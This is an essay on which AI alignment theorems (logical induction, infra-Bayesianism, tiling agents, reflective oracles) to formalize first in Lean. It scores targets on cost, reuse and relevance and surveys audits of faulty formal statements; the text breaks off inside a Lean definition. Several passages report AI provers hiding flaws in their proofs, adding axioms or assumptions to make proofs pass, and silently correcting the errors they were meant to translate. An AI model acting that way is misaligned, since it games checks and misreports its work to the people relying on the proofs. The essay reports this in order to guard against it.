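# Which alignment theorems to machine-check first

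## What machine-checking is, and which alignment theorems still lack it

AI alignment is the effort to make AI systems pursue the goals their designers intend. Part of the field is pure mathematics. Since about 2013, a small group of researchers, many of them at or close to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in Berkeley, has developed theories of how an idealized agent should reason about mathematics it has not yet proved, worlds too complicated for it to model, and other agents that reason as it does. The researchers proved their theorems in prose, for people to read. Some of the proofs run to dozens of pages, and some exist only as posts on an online forum.

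In machine-checking, someone writes the definitions, the theorem and the proof in a formal language, and a program called a proof assistant checks every step. The best-known proof assistants are Lean, Rocq (formerly Coq) and Isabelle. Writing mathematics in the language of such a program is called formalizing it. A theorem is machine-checked, or mechanized, once a proof assistant has accepted a complete formal proof of it. Most alignment theorems have never been machine-checked, and the order in which to check them depends on how much work each would take, what reusable mathematics the work would produce, and which open problems the theorem bears on.

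### How Lean checks a proof

Here is a complete theorem with its proof, from the lecture notes *Introduction to Lean*:

```lean
theorem exists_sq_four : ∃ n : Nat, n ^ 2 = 4 := ⟨2, rfl⟩
```

The part between the first colon and `:=` states that there is a natural number n whose square is 4. The part after `:=` is the proof, a pair of the number 2 and `rfl`, which proves the equation because both sides compute to the same value. If you change the 2 to a 3, Lean rejects the proof, because 3² computes to 9.

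Longer proofs are rarely this direct. People write them using tactics, small programs that search for the steps, or have an AI system write the code. Either way, Lean produces a fully explicit expression, the proof term, and passes it to the kernel, the small part of the program that checks whether a proof term proves the statement attached to it. Bugs in the tactics or the rest of Lean cannot let a false theorem through unless the kernel also has a bug. Freer and Subramanian (2026), in *Lean*, put the reference kernel at about 8,000 lines of C++.

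Other programmers have written their own kernels, so that a mistake in one would show up as a disagreement with the rest. Lean Kernel Arena's *Test "mathlib"*, part of a public benchmark for these checkers, runs them on the whole of Lean's main mathematical library, which is 112 million lines when exported in explicit form. The fastest checker accepts it in 63 seconds. Because a proof that can take years to find takes very little time to check, it hardly matters whether its author was a careful mathematician or an unreliable language model.

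The kernel cannot check whether a definition matches what the author meant. If someone formalizes a theory of agents and gets the definition of "agent" slightly wrong, Lean will still certify a correct theorem about the wrong thing. Freer and Subramanian call this specification risk, and no kernel reduces it. A person still has to read the trusted definitions, which determine what the final theorem means. This is quick for a theorem about prime numbers, because everyone agrees on what a prime is, but alignment theories mostly introduce their own objects, and far fewer people know how those should be defined.

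### Gaps and extra assumptions

Lean lets an author leave a proof blank by writing `sorry` in its place:

```lean
theorem exists_sq_five : ∃ n : Nat, n ^ 2 = 5 := sorry
```

No natural number has the square 5, so this statement is false. Lean still processes the line, with a warning that the declaration uses `sorry`. The word `sorry` is a placeholder for a missing proof, and it can be used whether or not a proof exists. A statement-only formalization consists of formal definitions and a formal theorem statement, with `sorry` in place of the proof. Other people, or AI systems, can then try to supply the proof. Lean FRO's *Lean AI formalization leaderboard* displays hard problems in this form. The top entry, Axiom Prover, has solved 264 of them.

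An author can also declare an axiom, a statement that Lean is to take as true:

```lean
axiom five_is_a_square : ∃ n : Nat, n ^ 2 = 5
```

This time Lean gives no warning, and the damage is greater, because every statement follows from a false axiom. The command `#print axioms`, followed by a theorem's name, exposes both devices by listing everything the proof assumes, including any `sorry` in a lemma it relies on. Ordinary mathematics in Lean rests on at most three standard axioms: propositional extensionality, which makes logically equivalent statements equal; quotient soundness, which makes related elements equal once a construction has merged them; and choice, which picks an element from any type that has one. Anything else on the list is an extra assumption and needs a defence.

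Such assumptions appear in serious work. *Mechanizing Gödel's Incompleteness Theorems and Provability Logic* (Saitou and Noguchi, 2026) points out that O'Connor's earlier treatment of Gödel's second incompleteness theorem took several facts needed for the proof as axioms. The machine therefore checked only that the theorem follows from those facts, which is useful but weaker than proving the theorem. A Lean mechanization is complete when it contains no `sorry` and adds no axioms to Lean's three standard ones.

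### Mathlib

Hardly anyone formalizes a theorem from nothing. Lean users build on Mathlib, a single community library of definitions and proved theorems that covers algebra, analysis, topology, probability and much else. Freer and Subramanian counted 266,437 theorems in Mathlib at the end of March 2026. In June, Lean FRO, the nonprofit that develops Lean, reported more than 270,000 theorems by more than 750 contributors. In August, Rothgang (2026), speaking for the Mathlib Initiative, which supports the library, reported 285,000 theorems about 135,000 definitions in *Introduction to Mathlib*, many of them generated automatically. The library therefore gained roughly 18,500 theorems in five months.

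The difficulty of machine-checking a theory outside the mainstream depends largely on whether those 285,000 include the parts it needs. A missing prerequisite can take more work than the theorem that requires it, and may have missing prerequisites of its own.

### Provability, Löb's theorem and fixed points

Several alignment theories concern agents that reason about their own reasoning, and they use the notation □φ from logic. In Peano arithmetic (PA), the usual axioms for the natural numbers, formulas and proofs are strings of symbols, so one can code each of them as a number. PA can then express "the number n codes a PA proof of φ" as a statement about numbers. □φ is the arithmetical sentence stating that some such n exists, which means that φ has a proof in PA. PA ⊢ φ also means that PA proves φ, but it is a statement about PA, whereas □φ is a sentence in PA's own language that PA's proofs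 can use. The same construction works for other formal systems. Saitou and Noguchi carried it out in Lean for a broad class of arithmetical theories, in a library called Foundation that is separate from Mathlib.

Löb's theorem, as Levine (2026), in *Math for AI Safety*, states it, is this:

> For any sentence φ, if PA ⊢ (□φ → φ), then PA ⊢ φ.

The implication □φ → φ amounts to "if PA proves φ, then φ is true". Anyone who trusts PA believes this for every φ, but by Löb's theorem, PA can prove it only for those φ that PA also proves. Gödel's second incompleteness theorem is the special case where φ is the false sentence 0 = 1. Then □φ → φ amounts to the claim that PA is consistent, so if PA proves its own consistency, it also proves 0 = 1. A sound formal system therefore cannot establish, as a general rule, that whatever it proves is true, which is awkward for an agent that wants to rely on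 its own future conclusions.

A fixed point of a map is a point that the map sends to itself. For example, f(x) = 1 − x has the fixed point ½, because 1 − ½ = ½. Fixed-point theorems guarantee that such a point exists without necessarily showing how to find it. Brouwer's theorem covers continuous maps from a closed ball of any finite dimension to itself. Kakutani's theorem covers maps that send each point to a set of points, and under suitable conditions it guarantees that some point belongs to the set it is sent to. Alignment theory needs these theorems when a prediction affects what it predicts. If announcing the probability p for an event makes the event's true probability f(p), the forecast is accurate exactly when f(p) = p.

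Logic has a similar fixed-point result, the diagonal lemma. For every formula θ(x) with one free variable, there is a sentence ψ that PA proves equivalent to θ applied to the code number of ψ, so ψ is in effect the statement that ψ itself has the property θ. Gödel took θ to be "is not provable", and the standard proof of Löb's theorem also uses the lemma. But the lemma involves no topology, so having it in a library doesn't help to formalize Brouwer's theorem.

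### The candidates

Logical induction, which Scott Garrabrant and colleagues introduced in 2016, assigns probabilities to sentences that nobody has yet proved or disproved. Standard probability theory gives every provable sentence probability 1 at once, which no real reasoner can do. For example, a reasoner who hasn't computed some remote decimal digit of π should give a probability of about one in ten that it is a 7. A logical inductor treats each sentence φ as a stock with a price ℙₙ(φ) on day n, while a slow process publishes new theorems. The defining condition, in Levine's summary, is that no polynomial-time trader with bounded risk can make unbounded profit. The central theorem is that some computable procedure meets this condition.

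Infra-Bayesianism is a theory of learning and decision by Vanessa Kosoy and Alex Appel. A Bayesian learner's usual guarantees assume that the true environment is among the hypotheses it considers, which is implausible when the environment is larger than the learner. In the simplest version of the theory, the agent works with a set of probability distributions and picks the policy that does best under the least favourable one. Infradistributions generalize these sets, as nLab's *infra-Bayesianism* explains. Many of the proofs are written in prose in forum posts. One post, *Proof section to an introduction to credal sets and infra*, expands the three-phase proof of a proposition from the original series, so a formalizer has more than one written argument to work from for at least some results.

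Tiling agents come from a 2013 paper by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff. Such an agent acts only when it has proved that the action serves its goal, and one possible action is to build a successor that follows the same rule. The natural way to approve the successor is to prove that whatever the successor proves is true. If both use the same formal system, this means proving □φ → φ for every relevant φ, but by Löb's theorem the system can prove □φ → φ only when it can already prove φ. Tiling-agent theory covers this obstacle and the ways around it. The name refers to reasoning that repeats from one generation to the next like tiles on a floor.

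Reflective oracles, which Benja Fallenstein, Jessica Taylor and Paul Christiano introduced in 2015, let programs predict other programs that consult the same oracle. The oracle answers questions of the form "does this program output 1 with probability greater than p?" A contrarian program could try to make the oracle wrong by querying it about its own output and doing the opposite. A reflective oracle avoids this problem because it may answer at random when the probability is exactly p. If the contrarian queries whether it outputs 1 with probability greater than ½, the oracle can answer yes or no with equal probability, and the contrarian then outputs 1 exactly half the time. This probability is again the fixed point of 1 − x. A fixed-point theorem like Kakutani's shows that consistent answers exist for all programs at once.

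The smaller frameworks use less mathematics. Finite factored sets represent a finite set of possibilities as a product of independent factors, which lets researchers infer which variables come before others. Cartesian frames represent an agent as a set of options, an environment as another set, and the world as a table of outcomes, one for each pair. Natural latents are variables that capture what the parts of a system have in common, and the theorems about them give conditions under which two observers' variables must carry the same information.

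### What has and has not reached a proof assistant

Searches by name on 6 December 2026 found no complete public mechanization of logical induction or of infra-Bayesianism. The evidence is thinner for the other two large theories, reflective oracles and tiling agents. Earlier searches found nothing for either. On 6 December, a single query combining several topics again found nothing for reflective oracles, but the search for tiling agents was not repeated. All of these searches would miss code in private or poorly indexed repositories, and they did not settle the status of the smaller frameworks. Some neighbouring results have been mechanized in Lean. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) mechanizes results on cooperation between programs that read each other's source code. Lean has also been used to mechanize a correctness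 proof for a debate protocol, in which AI systems argue before a judge.

Two other Lean projects are easy to mistake for work on the candidates. *A Relative-Computability Theory of Self-Improving Agents* (2026) shares a subject with tiling agents but develops a different theory, which is only partly formalized. Its Lean files include state transitions and a bound on the number of queries a learner makes to its teacher. They still lack the standard representation of oracle machines and several results that connect the Lean definitions to textbook computability theory. Until someone formalizes these, readers have to trust that the checked statements match the ones in the paper.

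*From Axioms to Algorithms* (2025) presents a Lean proof of the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem as a rigorous foundation for alignment. According to this classic result in economics, an agent whose preferences between gambles satisfy a few consistency axioms behaves as if it maximized the expected value of some utility function. Alignment researchers often use the theorem, but it holds for any consistent preferences, benevolent or not. The paper leaves all the candidates' theorems unproved in Lean.

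These alignment theorems probably lack machine-checked proofs because few people have tried to write them. The theories have few readers, and their definitions are not in any library. Difficulty alone is a poor explanation. In August 2026 Rothgang still listed Fermat's Last Theorem as in progress, and in September, according to Lean FRO, Anthropic announced a Lean formalization of it. None of the alignment proofs is nearly as long or as deep.

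## Three measures for comparing targets: cost, reuse and relevance

Logical induction, infra-Bayesianism and the other candidates use such different mathematics that nobody can rank them by inspection. They can be compared on three measures: cost (the work needed to machine-check a theorem), reuse (who else would use the code) and relevance (which open problem the result bears on). Each measure needs a definition strict enough that two people scoring the same theorem separately get similar numbers.

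Both scorers need to score the same target, which is one theorem from one paper, mechanized completely in one proof assistant with a dated version of its library. The date matters because Mathlib keeps growing, and a prerequisite missing today may be added within a few months.

### Cost

Formalization cost has four parts, all in hours of human work, with spending on AI converted into hours at an agreed wage.

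- Missing prerequisites are the definitions and theorems that the paper's proof relies on and that no available library contains. The scorer lists them, then lists whatever they need in turn, and stops at results the library already has.
- New definitions are the trusted definitions that the theory itself introduces.
- Proof steps are the work of turning the paper's argument into code that the proof assistant accepts, once the prerequisites and definitions exist.
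- Human review is the time that someone who knows both the theory and the proof assistant needs to confirm that the formal statement and its trusted definitions match the paper.

A definition that appears only inside the proof counts as part of the proof steps. A mistake there can break the proof but can't change the meaning of the theorem.

### Reuse

A target scores 0 for reuse if nobody outside the project would import the code, 1 if only further work on the same theory would, and 2 if the scorer can name a library or project outside the theory that would. A claim such as "probably useful in probability theory" earns no points unless the scorer names the library or project.

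The code also has to suit those other users. *Sorries Are Not the Hard Part* (Ilin and Nugent, 2026) describes how AI agents formalized Grothendieck's vanishing theorem, a graduate-level result in algebraic geometry. The agents wrote about 5,000 lines that Lean accepted, including 62 definitions of their own. An expert review found one of the 62 well made and many of the others too narrow. For example, the agents defined a construction only for abelian groups on a topological space, though it makes sense much more generally. Anyone who needs the general version has to build it, prove that the two agree, and transfer every theorem to it, which can be harder than starting again. Ilin and Nugent allow that such code could still be useful in a large repository that AI agents search, but not in a library like Mathlib that people curate. A high score for reuse therefore assumes that somebody does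 the work of designing the code well.

### Relevance

Scorers need a published list of open problems to judge relevance against, or each will rate their own favourite theory as relevant. One such list is the Math for AI Safety (MAIS) repository, which Levine describes as a living compilation of open problems, research agendas and unpublished manuscripts. The problems are numbered, and readers can submit solutions, corrections and new problems.

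A target scores 0 if no named problem needs the result. It scores 1 if a named problem needs the result but a paper proof would serve just as well, and 2 if a formal version would also help solve the problem.

MAIS-01, for example, concerns a version of Löb's theorem that counts symbols. Suppose a formal system S has a proof of □P → P that is k symbols long. Löb's theorem guarantees a proof of P, and the problem is to find the smallest bound F(k, |P|) on the length of that proof, where |P| is the length of the sentence P. Some programs cooperate only if they can find a short enough proof that the other will cooperate, and the bound would show how long a proof they may need to search for. A mechanized bounded Löb theorem plausibly scores 2. The constants in the bound depend on the exact proof system and on how it codes formulas as numbers, and a formal development has to fix both.

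Logical induction gets no credit from MAIS-01 because the problem as stated doesn't need it, even though Levine introduces it on the same page as a way for programs to form graded beliefs about each other. Another problem might need it, and scorers can use other published lists if they name the problem.

Some open questions are too unsettled for a formal version to help much. Manifund's *formalizing mathematical ai safety research in lean*, a funding proposal to formalize work by Vanessa Kosoy, John Wentworth and others, concedes that a lack of good definitions and conjectures holds back theoretical AI safety more than a lack of proofs does.

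### What recent projects cost

De Finetti's theorem is about infinite sequences of random quantities whose joint distribution stays the same when finitely many of them swap places. Such a sequence behaves as if someone first picked a probability distribution at random and then drew every term from it independently. Freer (2026), in *Three Roads to de Finetti's Theorem in Lean 4*, mechanized the theorem in three months with extensive help from Claude and GPT models. The library has over 42,000 lines, but it contains three separate proofs of the main implication, so a single proof would have taken less work.

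In *Formalization of three proofs of de Finetti's theorem*, Freer (2026) explains that Mathlib lacked something each proof needed. One needed a theory of reverse martingales, another needed long elementary estimates, and the last needed machinery for applying the mean ergodic theorem. Missing prerequisites depend on the proof as well as the theorem, so a scorer should use the known proof that takes the least work to formalize.

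*From Agents to Axioms* presents a Lean library for statistical learning theory, the mathematics of how well a model's performance on training data carries over to new data. The library has 20,080 lines and 412 theorems and lemmas. In May 2026, AI agents worked on it for 61 hours and 39 minutes and submitted each change as a pull request, a proposed edit that had to pass automatic checks. Of the 67 pull requests, 60 were merged. The run may not have produced the whole library, so lines divided by hours is not a reliable measure of speed. The checks tested whether the code compiled and which axioms it used, but did not compare the formal statements with a textbook, so the 61 hours exclude most of the human review.

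*lf-lean*, a February 2026 report by the software-verification company Theorem, describes using AI models to translate all 1,276 statements of the textbook *Logical Foundations* from Rocq to Lean. The models finished 1,237 without help. People solved six hard ones in about 15 hours, which let the models finish the remaining 33. Each translation came with a proof, checked in Rocq, that it was equivalent to the original.

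The company estimates that people would have needed 2.75 person-years, and so claims a 350-fold speed-up, but I would not base a budget on that number.

The 15 hours cover only the six hard statements and leave out the work of building the system that set and graded the tasks. The manual figure extrapolates from older verification projects, whose median output was 2,558 verified lines per person-year. Theorem's appendix applies this rate to 215,000 lines of proof and gets about 2.5 person-years, but 215,000 divided by 2,558 is about 84. The rate gives roughly 2.5 person-years only when applied to the 6,000 lines of the original textbook.

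The largest case is the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge released a Lean proof, found with Anthropic's Claude, of about 17 million lines in 175,187 files. Five days later, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, also using Claude, posted a compact version of about 76,000 lines and a more readable one of about 300,000. Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, reports that the theorem statements are identical to the originals and that the compact version passed every check.

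### What line counts measure

The compact proof is more than 200 times shorter than the original and proves the same theorems, so line counts depend heavily on how the code is written. They also depend on what is counted. For the textbook translation, *Autotranslation of Logical Foundations from Rocq to Lean* (Gross, 2026) gives about 60,000 lines of Lean and 720,000 of Rocq, while the company's later report gives 25,000 and 215,000. The later figures adjust for duplicates, since the published files contain 3,018 translations of the 1,276 statements, and count only the proofs on the Rocq side.

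Line count gives a rough idea of how much code someone has to store, compile and repair when the library changes, but it is a poor guide to difficulty. By that measure, the 159,000-line game theory project by Duclaux and colleagues would be twice as hard as the Riemann hypothesis.

Total lines are also a poor measure of how much a person has to read. Kallel and El Louadi (2026), in *Verification abundance, adjudication scarcity*, measured this for ten results that OpenAI published with Lean proofs in August 2026. The proofs came to 20.6 megabytes and the statements to 55.6 kilobytes, so a reviewer had to read only about 0.26% of the code. But the statements relied on 218 new definitions. One statement, for a disputed counterexample in the theory of operator algebras, took 223 lines and 22 new definitions. Kallel and El Louadi estimate that the right person could read it in an afternoon but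 would need days to certify it. They acknowledge that file size is a rough measure of reading effort and that their count treats easy and hard definitions alike. Even so, the number of new trusted definitions is a better guide to the effort of review than the length of the proof.

### Which costs have fallen

Proof steps have become much cheaper. In *Solving VeriContest with a Lean-Backed Rust Verifier* (2026), AI agents proved every theorem in a benchmark of verified programs, at a median of three minutes and about a dollar each. The benchmark supplied the specifications, and the developers do not yet know how well the result carries over to software without existing specifications. OpenAI's ten results cost under $2,000 each in computing, according to Kallel and El Louadi, although OpenAI did not disclose how many problems its model failed to solve.

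The vanishing theorem still needed work after it was proved. The agents took nine active days to complete the proof. An expert then spent a week reviewing the code, and the agents spent about two weeks responding. At standard prices the Claude usage would have cost about $13,000, though Ilin and Nugent used a $200 subscription. The rework improved the theorem statements and the organization of the files, but not the definitions. The review was entirely about whether other people could reuse the code. Checking the theorem's meaning was easy, because its statement used only definitions already in Mathlib.

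The Lean community blog's *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified the proof within a day, partly because Mathlib already contained a statement of the hypothesis that experts had vetted. Most alignment theorems would come with new definitions that no comparable group of experts has examined.

For theorems of that kind, review still takes a lot of work. *EconCSLib* (2026), which describes a Lean library for research on economics and computation, calls checking statements against the papers the key bottleneck. *LeanMarathon* (2026) describes a system in which an AI reviewer compares each target with its source before large-scale proving begins, because lemmas proved for the wrong theorem are wasted. The smallest budget in the Manifund proposal allots $3,000 a month to the salary of the person who would write the definitions and statements, and $200 to the AI that would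 do most of the proving.

Kallel and El Louadi argue that no machine can remove this cost. To prove that a formal statement matches an informal claim, a program would need a formal version of the claim, and someone would then have to check that version. The textbook translation avoided this problem because its source was already formal, but alignment papers are written in prose. The argument rules out only a proof that the two match, so an AI system could still read papers and definitions as well as an expert does. For *Vertex Operator Algebras in Lean* (2026), several AI models reviewed every chapter and main result, and the project corrected or narrowed statements that claimed too much. Such review may reduce this cost, though people still chose that project's targets and definitions.

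Supplying missing prerequisites takes less work than it used to, but only in part, because they include both definitions and proofs. Min, He and colleagues (2026) argue in *Theory-Level Autoformalization* that building the missing theory is the main work when a library lacks a whole field. They cite an AI-assisted formalization of a strong form of the prime number theorem that took three weeks, compared with a year and a half for an earlier human formalization of the basic theorem. The later project could build on the complex analysis already in Mathlib, so AI does not account for the entire difference.

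### How one machine learning paper chose its theorems

Furman, Wäldchen and colleagues (2026) mechanized two of their theorems about a simplified model of neural networks in *Benign Loss Landscapes Can Coexist with Worst-Case Hardness*. These were the two most important to the paper's argument, and the team chose them only because it could develop the prerequisites from what Mathlib already had. It left out a corollary that relied on real algebraic geometry and geometric invariant theory.

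AI models wrote the code. The authors reviewed the two main statements with their definitions and hypotheses, but did not go through the proofs line by line. The work exposed no major flaw, only an edge case in which the function to be learned is zero, which the authors covered with an added argument.

This is a sensible way to choose within one paper. It is less useful for comparing targets across theories, because every paper has a most important theorem, whether or not any open problem depends on it. The project also can't serve as a reference cost, because there are no complete records of the time, tokens or money it used.

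### A worked ranking

The numbers below are invented, and costs are in hours. Target A is a short theorem about unfamiliar objects, B has a long proof about familiar ones, and C needs a body of theory that the library lacks.

| Target | Prerequisites | Definitions | Proof | Review | Total | Reuse + relevance |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 0 | 30 | 40 | 50 | 120 | 1 + 2 = 3 |
| B | 10 | 5 | 400 | 10 | 425 | 2 + 1 = 3 |
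| C | 120 | 20 | 120 | 40 | 300 | 2 + 2 = 4 |

Dividing the points by the total cost gives a simple ranking, here in points per 100 hours:

| Target | Original costs | Proof cost cut tenfold | Proof and prerequisites cut tenfold |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 2.5 | 3.6 | 3.6 |
| B | 0.7 | 4.6 | 5.4 |
| C | 1.3 | 2.1 | 4.8 |

With the original hours, the order is A, C, B. If proofs take a tenth of the time and everything else is unchanged, B moves from last to first, because its 400 hours of proof become 40 and it needs little review. A barely benefits, since definitions and review made up two-thirds of its original hours. B overtakes C once proof time has fallen by a factor of about 2.8, and overtakes A at a factor of about 6.5.

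C's rank depends on how much of the missing theory AI can build. C overtakes A if building the prerequisites also takes a tenth of the work, but comes last if it remains laborious.

### How much the scores depend on guesses

A figure like 4.6 looks precise but rests on guesses, some of which matter more than others. If B's review takes 30 hours instead of 10, almost nothing changes at the original proof times, but after the tenfold cut in proof times, B falls to 3.5 and A is first again. A 20-hour error in the original estimate of B's proof time would shrink to two hours after the cut and leave the order unchanged. As proofs take less time, scorers should therefore spend more of their effort on estimating review time.

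Giving reuse and relevance equal weight is another guess. In the example with low proof costs, B stays ahead of A until relevance counts for about 2.2 times as much as reuse. Someone who cares only about alignment might weight relevance more heavily than that, and would then start with A. It is better to publish the separate scores, with a range for each cost, than a single total. It is also better to treat two targets as tied when plausible changes reverse their order.

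Relevance is the hardest score to defend. People can check cost estimates against finished projects and measure reuse by counting the projects that import a library. But so few alignment theorems have machine-checked proofs that there is almost no record of whether a formal version helps anyone solve an open problem. A score of 2 is therefore a prediction, and the scorer should write down which step of the problem the formal version would make easier, so that someone who works on the problem can disagree.

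## Is a formal statement enough, or is the proof needed?

People often discover that a statement is wrong when they try to prove it, so a formalizer who writes only the formal statement gives up that check. Stopping at the statement would save most of the human work on proof steps, because AI systems now prove many formal statements easily and the formalizer could leave the proving to them.

### The case for statements alone

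*Theoretical Alignment's Second Chance*, a LessWrong post from December 2024, argued that alignment theorists should prepare for superhuman Lean-proving models, which it expected soon, by agreeing on definitions and writing down their questions. For a while those models would still be poor at planning long projects, so researchers could give them problems as they might to a brilliant PhD student. The bottleneck would then be posing problems well rather than solving them. The post also insisted on formal verification of theoretical results, because models tended to hide or play down the flaws in their proofs. On this view, proofs are still needed, but machines can write them instead of people.

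The post gave theorists two to three months to prepare for the provers, which arrived most of a year later than forecast. In April 2025 the open model DeepSeek-Prover-V2 solved 49 of 658 problems in PutnamBench, a set of undergraduate competition problems in Lean. The lecture notes *Auto-formalization of mathematics with Lean* report that a system called Aleph-Prover solved 668 of 672 in January 2026.

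*A dataset of formalised theorem statements from the Annals of Mathematics* (Browning, Ledvinka and colleagues, 2026) states the main results of 50 recent papers in Lean, without proofs. Writing the statements by hand took ten months. Between 17 August and 2 October 2026, outside teams submitted accepted proofs of 40 of the results, with no limits on computing budget or human help. Stating these theorems took longer than proving most of them, much as the post had predicted.

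The post's assumption about planning has held up less well. AI agents already work on formalization projects for days at a time, so the period in which models could solve problems but not organize the work was probably short.

Miranda (2026), in *Asking the Right Question*, gives a different reason to concentrate on statements. Most people cannot audit the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, but its statement is short, so a person can check the statement and let the kernel check the proof. Miranda also warns that a wrong statement with a valid proof is worse than no proof.

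### How statements go wrong

Yanahama and Sannai (2026), in *Lean Atlas*, give a tiny example. Suppose an AI system has to formalize 3/2 = 1.5 and leaves out the type of the numbers. Lean takes them to be natural numbers, for which division rounds down, and the system ends up with the proposition 3/2 = 1:

```lean
example : 3 / 2 = 1 := rfl
example : (3 : ℝ) / 2 = 1.5 := by norm_num
```

Lean accepts both lines, but only the line that mentions the real numbers, ℝ, expresses the original claim.

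A statement can also be vacuous, or true only because nothing satisfies its hypotheses. *Formal Conjectures* (2026) describes a Google DeepMind project that has collected 7,559 mathematical statements in Lean. One of the project's definitions required every coefficient of a polynomial to be odd. In Lean, a polynomial has a coefficient for every power of x, and the coefficients above its degree are 0, which is even. No polynomial met the definition, so any theorem about such polynomials would have been vacuously true.

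Other statements are too weak. Venturim, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *What Has Actually Been Proved?*, found one in a project on sets of integers with no three evenly spaced members. The original bound has a single constant c that works for every set, but the Lean version let c depend on the set, which makes the bound much weaker.

Attempting a proof is a good way to find false statements. The *Formal Conjectures* team regularly runs AlphaProof, Google DeepMind's prover, on the whole collection to look for proofs and disproofs, and the results mostly reveal faulty statements. The LessWrong post *Lies, Damned Lies, and Proofs* offers an explanation, which it presents as lore among practitioners, without hard data. A programmer can often fix a bug by changing what the program does, but a proof has to reach a fixed goal, so a stubborn gap is more likely to mean that the theorem is wrong.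 Under the heading *Interactive theorem proving is not adversarially robust*, the post also warns that an AI system may introduce axioms to make its proof easier.

### Measured error rates

Several audits have counted the errors. *miniF2F-Lean Revisited* (2025) covers miniF2F, a set of mostly school-level competition problems that people formalized by hand. Browning and colleagues reviewed their own statements in depth, then asked AI models to look for mistakes. The *Formal Conjectures* team re-examined a frozen set from its collection. To test AI translation, Zhang, Gallardo Candela and colleagues gave 227 textbook statements to an agent built on GPT-5.2 (*Beyond Compilation*, 2026). Bai, Li and colleagues had agents formalize 20 optimization papers, including the proofs (*Paper2Lean*, 2026).

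| Audit | Who wrote the statements | Number checked | Number wrong |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| *miniF2F-Lean Revisited* | People | 488 | About 40% |
| Browning and colleagues | People | 50 | 11 (22%) |
| *Formal Conjectures* | People, some with AI tools | 100 | At least 14 (14%) |
| Zhang and colleagues | AI agent | 198 that compiled | At least 54 (27%) |
| Bai and colleagues | AI agents | 494, with complete proofs | 21 (4%) |

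The audits used different standards, so we can't use their percentages to rank people against AI. But the audits show that skilled people often make these mistakes and miss them in review. In April 2025, nearly four years after miniF2F was released, researchers reported five new errors in it. *Advocate for Complete Benchmarks for Formal Reasoning* (2025) cites this history in arguing that authors should publish formal proofs along with their statements.

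Of the 291 fixed errors that *Formal Conjectures* classifies, 48% misrepresented the source, for example by dropping a hypothesis or using the wrong quantifier. Another 35% came from overlooking how Lean treats an object, such as including 0 in the natural numbers. Only one was a mathematical error in the source.

Browning and colleagues' results also give some support for formalizing statements alone. Besides the 11 mistakes in the Lean code, the AI audit found seven papers whose published theorem was false as written because it lacked an assumption, usually a trivial one. For example, one inequality has log ℓ on its larger side and fails at ℓ = 1, where the logarithm is 0. Nobody had to formalize a proof to find these errors. After the audit and corrections, nobody had reported another error in the 50 statements, even though 40 of them had been proved.

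Newer models also translate more accurately. When Zhang and colleagues tested GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, their automatic judges rejected 54 translations that compiled, but a closer review classified only four as translation errors. Claude Opus 5.5 was one of the two models that did the closer review, so it was partly reviewing its own translations. Nobody reviewed the accepted translations from the two tested models in the same way.

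Almost all of these statements use standard mathematical definitions, so the error rate for alignment theories, which mostly need new ones, is probably higher.

### What a finished proof leaves open

All 21 unfaithful items in Bai and colleagues' projects came with complete proofs. Attempting a proof exposes a false statement, but a vacuous or weakened statement is easier to prove than the intended one, so the prover finishes without any sign that the statement is unfaithful.

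The search for a proof can introduce errors. After repeated failures, Bai and colleagues' agents could add an assumption to the statement, and in one case the agents assumed key facts they should have derived. *LeanSide* (2026) describes a similar problem in a system that translates students' proofs into Lean. Experts judged the translation unfaithful for 18 of 1,038 correct steps and 22 of 117 incorrect steps. In 12 cases, a student had made a small error that stopped the step from compiling, and the system silently corrected it.

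A Lean proof may also differ from the written proof. In *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) gave ChatGPT a true inequality with an incorrect proof, which factored x³ − x² − x + 1 as (x − 1)(x + 1)², and asked for the same argument in Lean. ChatGPT returned a valid proof that used the correct factors, (x − 1)²(x + 1), so the Lean code did not support the original argument.

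Bastounis and colleagues found larger mismatches in OpenAI's work on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids. One lemma in the paper needs four extra derivatives of a function to bound its output, while the closest Lean theorem needs five. They say the Lean proof doesn't confirm the paper's lemma, but they don't claim the lemma is false. The same could happen with an alignment proof from a forum post. A machine-checked theorem would show that the result is true, but anyone relying on a lemma from the post would have to formalize that lemma as well.

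### Cheaper checks

A formalizer can test a definition without proving the main theorem. The simplest way is to write a test lemma, a small fact that should be easy to prove if the definition is right. For example, the polynomial x + 1 has only odd coefficients, and trying to prove this as a lemma would have exposed the faulty definition above. *Formal Conjectures* contains 2,144 such tests, and about 98% of them have proofs.

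It also helps to prove that at least one object satisfies a definition and that a theorem's hypotheses can all hold together. The lecture notes describe a project on elementary functions in which some corollaries depend on a condition that nobody has shown to hold in even one case. The project therefore labels those corollaries as possibly vacuous.

Checking a formal statement against its known consequences is a stronger test. *Formal Conjectures* often states solved special cases beside an open conjecture. If a prover disproves a case known to be true, the formal definitions contain an error.

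If the library lacks a result that the theorem needs, the formalizer can state that result as a hypothesis and prove the rest. For example, someone could prove "if Kakutani's theorem holds, then a reflective oracle exists" before anyone adds Kakutani's theorem to Mathlib. Lean then checks everything except the hypothesis. A reader can see the hypothesis in the theorem statement, whereas an `axiom` elsewhere in the project is easier to miss. The formalizer still has to word the hypothesis carefully, because a false one would make the theorem vacuous.

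If a theorem is stated without a proof, it is better to mark it with Lean's `proof_wanted` keyword than to end it in `sorry`. *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman, 2026) explains that Lean lets later proofs cite a theorem that ends in `sorry` as if it were proved. With `proof_wanted`, Lean checks that the statement makes sense but doesn't let other proofs use it.

### A definition with one wrong symbol

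Reflective oracles show how a test lemma works in an alignment theory. Let `run O M` be the probability that program M outputs 1 when it can consult oracle O. Let `O M p` be the probability that the oracle answers yes to the question "does M output 1 with probability greater than p?" The definition, leaving out the details of how programs work, is then:

```lean
abbrev Oracle (Prog : Type) := Prog → ℝ → ℝ

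def Reflective {Prog : Type} (run : Oracle Prog → Prog → ℝ)
    (O : Oracle Prog) : Prop :=
  ∀ M p, 0 ≤ O M p ∧ O M p ≤ 1 ∧
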